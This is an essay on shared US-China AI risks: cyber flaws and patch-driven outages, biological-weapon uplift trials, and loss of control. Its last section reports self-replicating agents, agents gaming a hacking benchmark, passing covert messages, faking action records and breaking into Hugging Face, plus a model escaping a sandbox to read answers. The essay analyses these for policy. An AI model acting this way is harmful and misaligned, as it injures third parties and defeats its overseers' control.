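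Companies can fix flaws faster when they own the code. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that businesses using Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that the Linux project patched over a thousand in one month in autumn 2026. Anthropic has since said it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them. Patching may therefore stop being the weak point for large, well-funded software, but it will probably remain one for volunteer projects, and for hospitals and utilities that cannot easily take a machine out of service.

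### The outages of November 2026

Hurried patching can also do damage. On Thursday 12 November, more than 450 million users of Microsoft 365 lost email. Over the next five days, problems affected air traffic across the United States, the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency. In the Wall Street Journal article *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, McMillan (2026) describes security staff struggling with a very large number of patches for flaws that AI had found.

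US officials found no cyberattack behind the recent tech outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called them separate outages linked to "maintenance and technical changes" in testimony quoted in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). According to the Associated Press, Clayton attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch vulnerabilities.

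The other cases are weaker evidence of a link to AI. Flights stopped after engineers replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which flooded an older system with data. Chase blamed a software bug, Apple blamed an internal update, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the outages. According to the official account, hurried security patching caused at least one of them and may have contributed to others, so defenders can't simply install every patch as soon as it arrives.

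The outages also raised fears of a foreign attack, which senior officials spent days trying to calm. Similar failures during a crisis over Taiwan would be more dangerous, because a government might mistake its own botched update for the first attack of a war. Both powers have an interest in avoiding that mistake.

### Who gets the ability and whom it hurts

Advanced hacking ability is spreading beyond the companies that developed it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 about five months earlier, in June, which fits the institute's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap. Neither model completed the institute's hardest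 range.

Criminals have started to use AI in attacks, though less dramatically than many people feared. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap open models and hacking software originally meant for security testing, and they exploited no new weaknesses.

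AI has let small groups attack faster and at larger scale, but they have not yet shown that they can do anything new. The National Cyber Security Centre's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes a similar judgement about hostile actors in general and does not expect AI to change their goals much. An organisation that installs patches and protects its passwords can still stop many of these attacks. That could change once models that find new flaws are as easy to obtain as models that exploit known ones.

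Two attacks in 2017 show how widely the damage can spread. Both used an exploit that the NSA had developed and lost control of. WannaCry, which the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, disrupted British hospitals and also hit Chinese universities and petrol stations. It came two months after Microsoft released a patch. NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion.

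Most attacks are more selective. A spy wants one ministry's files, and many Russian-speaking ransomware gangs avoid victims in Russia. An AI agent that can choose its targets may make attacks easier to confine to one country. The argument for a common threat is therefore strongest for attacks that spread by themselves and for groups that don't care whom they harm, and weak for ordinary espionage and extortion, even when the attackers use AI.

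### A weapon and a defence worth keeping

A state gives up a capability only if it fears the harm more than it values the advantage, and both governments value this one highly. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude Code tool to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers, who broke into a small number of the targets. The model they used was much weaker than Mythos Preview, but it did an estimated 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. It also made things up, such as login details that didn't work.

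American agencies want the same help. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites reports from June that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations, and presumes the targets were China and Iran. This second-hand account in an opinion article is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own disclosure, but it would be surprising if an electronic spying agency ignored such a tool.

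Glasswing has military value too, although its purpose is defensive. A patch for Firefox protects users in both China and the United States. Until a flaw is patched, however, it could be used in an attack, and the list of unpatched flaws belongs to a company that works with one government. No public evidence shows that the NSA has used the list, but Chinese officials would still have reason to worry about it, and their intelligence services would have reason to try to steal it.

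Limiting AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities makes less sense the more that ability helps defenders. Anthropic argues that the same skills that make models dangerous to software also make them invaluable for repairing it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Security experts once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but defenders now rely on them.

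Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. Attackers can let an agent run freely and accept its mistakes, but a company that did the same on its own network might shut itself down. The November outages support his concern, though the record number of patches supports the more hopeful long-term view. The length of the transition matters more to governments than which side eventually gains the advantage. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months.

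A US order restricting Anthropic's models shows how hard it is to keep such a tool for one side. According to Goldstein, the Commerce Department told the company in June to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, citing only unspecified national security concerns. Such an order treats AI as a weapon to keep from foreigners, but it also takes a defensive tool away from allied banks and software companies.

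By 11 July, the South China Morning Post had reported that the US was easing its ban on Mythos. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the model had worried senior officials in both the US and China, which had by then agreed to new talks. Even a strict ban would have had a limited effect, because by November anyone with enough computing power could get comparable hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

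### Where to set a threshold

The earliest possible threshold is the ability to find serious, previously unknown software flaws. Mythos Preview crossed it by April 2026, and the evidence is unusually solid because maintainers can confirm each flaw. But a limit at this threshold would stop defenders from using AI to find and repair the same flaws, and it would cover many useful coding models. Requiring that flaws found by a model be reported would make more sense than banning the search for them.

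A later threshold is the ability to complete a whole attack without human help. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of ability worried Anthropic's testers most, because Mythos Preview could combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack. Testers can measure it with repeatable tests on a cyber range, but the result depends on the target. Models have crossed this threshold for networks with no one defending them, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Public tests have not yet shown how reliably models can beat an alert security team. AISI plans to test this on ranges with active monitoring and live responses.

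OpenAI's highest level for hacking, Critical, is close to this threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed GPT-6 Astra in August after the model reached that level, and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of helping defenders find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI released Astra in early September while acknowledging that it met the Critical threshold, so the delay gave defenders about a month.

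The third possibility is to set the threshold at the point where attackers using AI outpace defenders. This comes closest to measuring the danger, because a model that finds many flaws does little harm if users install the patches before attackers can exploit them. Suppose an attacker learns of a flaw on the same day as the maintainers and has a working exploit one day later. Serious flaws in the Glasswing project took two weeks to patch on average. If users then took another 45 days to install the patch, they would be exposed for 58 days. An attacker whose model wrote the exploit instantly would gain only one more day, while halving the time it takes to write and install the patch would cut the exposure to about four weeks.

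This threshold is hard to use, though, because it depends on a whole country's defences as well as on the model. The same model could be tolerable for a bank that patches in a day and disastrous for a water company that patches once a year. To measure it, the US and Chinese governments would each have to reveal how badly protected their infrastructure was, and they would have the figures only after attackers had begun to outpace defenders.

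For rival states, the most workable threshold is probably the ability to complete attacks on actively defended networks. They would restrict publishing the weights of models that reach it, but not building or using those models. Each government could keep its own hackers and defensive tools. Both would benefit from keeping the ability away from criminals for longer, and defenders could use the time to install patches. Theft would remain a problem, as it does for any closed model.

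There is little time to agree on such a limit. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. China would also lose more than the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and Beijing gains customers and influence from them. Chinese officials might reasonably ask what American companies would be giving up, since they mostly keep their weights private already.

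## Helping small groups make biological weapons

The United States and China should find it easier to keep help with biological weapons out of public models than to restrict hacking tools. Each government wants the best hacking model for its own agencies, but neither gains much if terrorists can make a pathogen. The pathogen could also infect people in either country. A contagious disease that breaks out in Chicago can reach Shanghai within days, and the attackers have no reliable way to confine it to one country.

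Contagion is the main reason to treat biological weapons as the clearest case of a common threat. An outbreak does equal harm whether the attackers used an American or a Chinese model. Neither government can prevent one alone, because a group that one country shuts out may find a model or a supplier in the other. Brundage and Werner add that every advance by the two powers makes powerful systems easier for others to copy. They think the risk of a rogue group releasing a new pathogen would be hard to eliminate, but that the two countries would have a better chance together.

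Some of the weapons that developers worry about are not contagious. A toxin or a nerve agent mostly harms people near the attack, so a government might care much less if criminals used one against its rival. Anthropic and several other developers put chemical and biological weapons under the same threshold. An agreement that relied on contagion would need a narrower threshold, covering only contagious weapons.

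### How a trial measures uplift

Uplift is the advantage a model gives people over other help, usually the internet. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 beginners to use a model and the internet, and 100 to use the internet alone. If 15 people in the first group succeed and 10 in the second, the uplift is five percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. But luck could easily explain this. If the model made no difference and everyone had a 12.5% chance of success, a gap at least that large in the model's favour would still appear about one time in six. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of five percentage points or more in the model's favour would appear by luck less than one time in a thousand.

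Rare successes are harder to study. If a model raised the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, a trial with 200 people would probably record no successes in either group. Yet if 1,000 people seriously tried to make a weapon, the expected number of successes would rise from one to three.

### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, models were doing very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a note for METR (2026) by one of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial so far. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work.

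*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The research group Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together stood in for the work of reconstructing a virus. Of the participants, 77 chosen at random had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

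Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so there was no sign that the models helped people finish. They may have helped people get part of the way. The group with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62.

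That range is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two-fifths of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

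Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. But they might also use much better models. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in its last weeks and are now about 16 months old. Open-weight models trail the frontier by at most a year on the estimates given earlier, so anyone can probably now download a model at least as capable as those the novices used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

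Even a large uplift in the laboratory might not increase the danger proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is an informed guess, because forecasters have no record of AI-assisted outbreaks.

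### Trials at the computer

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that models may help people substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work in biology. It reports that in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without them across eight sets of computer-based tasks.

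Trained people may benefit too. In trials for Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet, although the graders considered none of their plans fully workable. Experts need less help to become dangerous and can more easily spot a wrong answer, so a trial with novices could miss the first people whom a model makes capable of an attack.

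A November 2026 trial used another AI model as its baseline. The developer of a model called Beam asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus and compared Beam's help with that of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot AI model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small, covered a single pathogen and produced no statistically significant result. A comparison between two models also measures only what the new one adds, so it could show no uplift even if both were dangerous.

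### What developers decided in 2026

Developers have to choose safeguards before they have evidence from a large trial. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift from Claude Opus 4 and released it with stronger protections (*System card*, 2025). OpenAI did much the same that July, treating its ChatGPT agent as having reached its High level for biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence.

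By 2026, Anthropic was treating its best models as past its lower threshold, which concerns help with known weapons. It was harder to decide whether they had reached the higher threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help attackers with plenty of resources. On 1 September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

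Three weeks later, the company placed Claude Opus 5.5 between the same two thresholds. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that limited how well it could replace scarce experts. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

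These are a company's judgements about its own products, and they depend heavily on which weaknesses its experts consider disqualifying. However, Anthropic introduced safeguards before concluding that its models had reached the higher threshold. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

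### Precaution and proof

Officials could use Hong's trial to support opposite policies without misreading the data. People with models did no better at completing the core tasks, which supports leaving a model unrestricted until there is proof of harm. But the pooled estimate allows for more than a doubling of success, which supports withholding a model until there is proof of safety.

Precaution can make sense even when a model is probably harmless. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of adding 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, and a 90% chance of adding nothing. The expected cost is $1 billion a year, so safeguards costing $200 million would be worth having if they removed most of the risk.

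Proof also takes time. Nearly eight months passed between the start of Hong's trial and its publication. Anthropic made the four judgements on its 2026 models, from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, in less time. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly describes precautionary safeguards as one possible response when a model can remove a known obstacle to an attack, even if no one has yet simulated the whole attack.

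But the safeguards can get in the way of medicine. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% because it had been stopping too much harmless work. The model continued to block dual-use virology and toxicology. Some of the people who lose that help are the ones a country would rely on in an outbreak, which is a good reason to offer them vetted access.

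### Skill and materials

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle, because making a weapon takes practical skill that people learn in the laboratory, along with equipment and materials that a chatbot cannot supply. The case of Aum Shinrikyo gives this view some support. The Japanese cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons in the 1990s failed. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon.

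*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written on behalf of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, replies that "skill" covers abilities of very different difficulty. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented can take years to learn, but a beginner can pick up basic techniques in days or weeks. The paper contends that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 alone.

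The results of Hong's trial partly support each side. Only nine of the 153 novices finished the core tasks after eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory, which suggests that weeks of practice are not enough for most people. Yet more than half of those without an AI model managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

Some of the failures that looked like poor technique were due to the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on a reanalysis of one of the tasks by SecureBio and RAND. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 participants with access to models as having chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task. Laboratory notebooks showed that many of the 56 had used the wrong materials or method in their last attempt, and only 29 had a plan that could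 have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. They expect greater uplift in future trials, but only a new trial can show whether better advice produces more successes.

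Getting materials is still an obstacle, and governments can make it harder. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis arguing that cutting off both information and materials may stop a lone attacker. If skill matters less as models improve, prevention will have to rely more on checks on suppliers.

### If one state has a secret programme

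The same analysis treats state programmes differently. A government can usually get the materials and experts it wants, so other governments mostly have to deter it. The common interest could survive a secret programme, because a government that wanted such weapons for itself would still prefer terrorists not to have them. The Soviet Union, which had a secret programme, would have gained nothing from sharing its methods with a cult.

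A biological weapons programme is also dangerous to the country that runs it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people nearby. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so a leak of a contagious agent could have killed far more.

Models at Anthropic's two thresholds would differ in their usefulness to a military planner. A state that already employs trained biologists would gain little from a model that brings a beginner up to their level, but it could gain a lot from one that replaces the rarest experts. States can therefore share an interest in the lower threshold more easily than in the higher one, even though the higher one covers the worse weapons.

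Suspicion of a biological weapons programme may do more damage than the programme itself. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and vaccine research can look like weapons research. American officials have questioned China's compliance with the treaty, and Chinese officials have made accusations about American laboratories abroad. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases, and Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that some involved state-backed research groups. Anthropic claimed only that the research could support weapons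 development, which is weaker than evidence that a government intended to build a weapon.

A government would hesitate to share the results of its AI tests with a rival it suspected of running a biological weapons programme, because a list of the ways a model can help make such weapons would be useful to that programme. The two governments could still agree to keep such help out of public and open-weight models, because neither would have to open its laboratories to the other to comply.

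## Acting outside human control

Keeping biological help out of public models restrains people who want to misuse them. It does nothing about damage that an AI system causes when nobody has asked for it. News reports of such damage often speak of an AI "escaping" or "going rogue", which can mean any of four behaviours:

- **Acting without supervision:** an agent works with nobody checking its steps. Companies pay for this, and it is usually harmless.
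- **Exceeding permission:** an agent does something its operators did not allow, such as using a password it came across by chance.
- **Self-replication:** a system starts a working copy of itself on another machine.
- **Resisting shutdown:** a system acts to stop its operators from switching it off.

| Behaviour | Danger to a state other than the developer's own |
|---|---|
| Acting without supervision | None by itself, but people notice other failures later |
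| Exceeding permission | Real if the agent reaches foreign computers, though the developer can still stop it |
| Self-replication | Serious once copies run on machines the developer cannot switch off |
| Resisting shutdown | Limited while the system stays on its developer's computers, serious if it also copies itself |

The danger an AI agent poses to a foreign state depends mostly on whether anyone can still stop it. If an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing can demand that Washington have the company shut it down. But if the agent has copied itself to thousands of computers in many countries and resists removal, the company can no longer stop it, and neither government can protect itself alone.

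### Experiments in self-replication

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported some of the first evidence that AI agents can replicate themselves in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They tested agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They told each agent to replicate itself on the computer where it was running, and counted a trial as a success if a separate copy was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the program running its own model because it suspected a conflict with the new copy.

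The next year, the team extended the work to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Each agent had to gain access to a target device, transfer its files, install missing software and start the copy. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials. One of these had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion.

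These tests left out much of what would make self-replication dangerous. The researchers told the agents to replicate, gave them their own weights and supplied a machine that could run the copy. No defender tried to find and remove the copy. In the 2024 test of shutdown avoidance, someone had to add code that ordered the agent to copy itself when a shutdown signal arrived. The 2025 study also reports that agents copied themselves without being explicitly told to after finding signs of an impending shutdown. That behavior is more worrying, but the researchers had built the scenario to test for it.

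The success rates are also imprecise because there were few trials. Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 81%.

The Fudan researchers fairly complained that OpenAI and Google had reported a low risk of self-replication in their models without publishing enough detail about the software used with them for others to repeat the tests. The Fudan team published its software. It also had a good reason to choose open-weight models. An agent that relies on a closed model can copy its own software elsewhere, but the copy stops working when the company turns off the model.

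Britain's AISI built RepliBench, a benchmark that separately tests the skills a system would need to replicate in the real world. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers they would use and keep access to them. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate successfully or would try to without being told. *SOCK* (2025), which presents another benchmark, also found significant obstacles to lasting self-replication, including difficulty retaining earlier information.

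Those results are more than a year old. In a May 2026 test, agents had to break into a target computer and start a copy there, and those using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. Anthropic keeps that model's weights on its own servers, so an outside test could not show the model making an independent copy of itself. It is harder to tell how long any copy could survive once people were trying to remove it.

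### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. About 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared store of software packages as a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95%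 of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The trouble began because some of the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, so agents with an impossible task kept looking for another way to pass.

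Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. However, in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would check a record of their actions and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents began looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

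The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nothing suggests that they chose Hugging Face to harm it.

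Even so, they used login details left exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers, gain administrator-level access and download four private collections of code. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this deceptive. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

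The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though agents using the same model had joined the attack. They saw no sign that the model lied but could not rule this out. OpenAI also chose which dates they examined and could remove confidential information, although they judged that it had not secretly withheld anything important to their conclusions. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the classification of motives, which the investigators did not have time to check in detail.

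### What OpenAI could and could not stop

OpenAI lost control of whom its agents communicated with, what they could reach on the internet and whose computers they attacked. It was also slow to understand what was happening, despite several warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an earlier message board, but they decided that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the software store. Staff fixed the problem they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents were using a new message board.

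Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and announced a break-in three days later. OpenAI did not find evidence linking its agents to the break-in until 20 July. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Agents also took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers that day. An attack can therefore outlast the agents that start it, even if no model copies itself.

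OpenAI kept control of the models. The agents sent commands to other companies' machines but depended on models running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by shutting those models down. It ended all training and use of the main research model on 25 July and shut down the last known version from the same family on 29 July.

Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions, but these were small experiments aimed at deceiving the automated scorer. When their stolen login details stopped working, some agents told the others or waited for access to return.

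The agents also showed little attachment to their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs, because the results would help the others. One agent agreed to a request on the message board to accept "permadeath". A safety test that checked only for self-preservation would have missed this behaviour. A group of agents can be hard to stop even if each is willing to be shut down, as long as others carry on the work.

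OpenAI argues that the versions its customers use are much safer. In sandbox tests after the incident, adding the instructions and software from its products could cut agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. A hundredfold reduction in the 1,200 agents on the message board would still leave 12, and a single agent started the main board. Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Safeguards in commercial products also don't protect against models that a company or an army uses internally without them.

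Cotra is much more alarmed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. In August, Cotra expected that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a secret, lasting operation inside an AI company. These agents could weaken the company's monitoring, bring newer models into the operation and gain control as people handed over more of their work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

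This route is plausible, but "halfway" is a subjective judgement of severity. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has shown that they had a goal that would have outlasted it. One reader replied to Cotra that communicating and hiding information may simply have helped the agents complete a task. That explanation makes a deliberate plan to gain power less likely, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless, because a company could unintentionally create the same incentive in a much longer project.

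### Kimi K3 and its open door

Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, also got past the limits of a test environment that summer. Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, quotes the report by Frontier Security, the American firm that ran the test. The firm gave the model a security problem in an environment built with AISI's testing software. Most websites were blocked, but a configuration mistake left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable. The model discovered this, downloaded the test's published files and read the answer.

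Kimi K3 did not hack anyone, as The Next Web (2026) points out. It used a connection that the testers had left open by accident and took an answer that anyone could download. Some headlines, such as The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*, made this sound more like the Hugging Face attack than it was. The incident is good evidence that a Chinese model will cheat when it can, but not that it will attack a third party to do so.

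The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 was also significantly weaker at hacking than the latest frontier models. A stronger model in the same environment might have looked for a way out even without the configuration mistake.

But Kimi K3 is in one respect harder to control than the model that drove the July attack. OpenAI could restrict access to its research model's weights, but Moonshot cannot recall copies of weights it has published. Clark (2026) observes in *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI safety assume a small number of companies that can intervene in how people use their models. Published weights undermine that assumption. They also remove an obstacle to self-replication, because an agent built on an open-weight model can download the weights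 instead of stealing them.

Other evidence about Chinese agents is more limited. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that some of these agents have behaved deceptively, and that a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents can be "untrustworthy". None of this is comparable to the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents. The difference may be due to safer models, weaker models or less disclosure, but public evidence is not enough to determine which.

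### Hostile to neither side

Loss of control could threaten both rival powers because an uncontrolled AI system does not carry out its government's policy. Somebody chooses a missile's target, but an AI that needs computing power, money or information has a reason to take them wherever they are easiest to get, which could be in either country. The July agents attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold something useful, and agents also attacked OpenAI's own computers.

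Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that AI models cross borders as ordinary products, whereas a handful of states keep nuclear weapons in known places under a chain of command. By September 2026, Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, and American companies were among the users. A dangerous fault in a popular Chinese model could therefore do harm in the United States before any model had escaped human control.

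The comparison with a pathogen also suggests setting a threshold at the point where a system makes more than one lasting replacement for every copy that defenders remove. Suppose 100 copies are running, and each starts 0.8 lasting copies on average before defenders remove it. After 20 rounds, about one copy is left. If each starts 1.2 copies instead, there are about 3,800. Neither China nor the United States can control this replacement rate alone, because copies that China clears from its own networks could return from computers in the United States.

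A ban on any system that *can* copy itself would be much too strict. The Fudan experiments suggest that ordinary models could do so in 2024 if given the files and a suitable computer. A better test would measure how many copies survived while defenders tried to find and remove them. The result would depend on the model's size as well as its skill. The largest models need expensive hardware whose owners would probably notice an intruder, while a small model could hide on far more machines but would be less capable.

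An uncontrolled system may harm one state more than the other even if it is hostile to neither. An accident is likely to do its first damage inside the developer's own network, and a rival might welcome a limited failure that embarrassed the company and slowed its work. The system could also keep a bias from its original job. A military agent trained to attack Chinese networks might keep attacking them more than others after its American operators lost control, making it more dangerous to China. The argument that an uncontrolled system threatens both states is strongest for a general-purpose system that can survive outside its developer's reach and grow faster than people can remove it. It is much weaker for a single break-in, even a large one.

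### If only the other side's AI looks unsafe

A government can accept that an uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone and still believe that only its rival could create one. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has come close to this view. According to Thorbecke, Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". Xu speaks for a company and also called for balance, so his remarks are not evidence of government policy. But the same reasoning would suit any country that wants to catch up.

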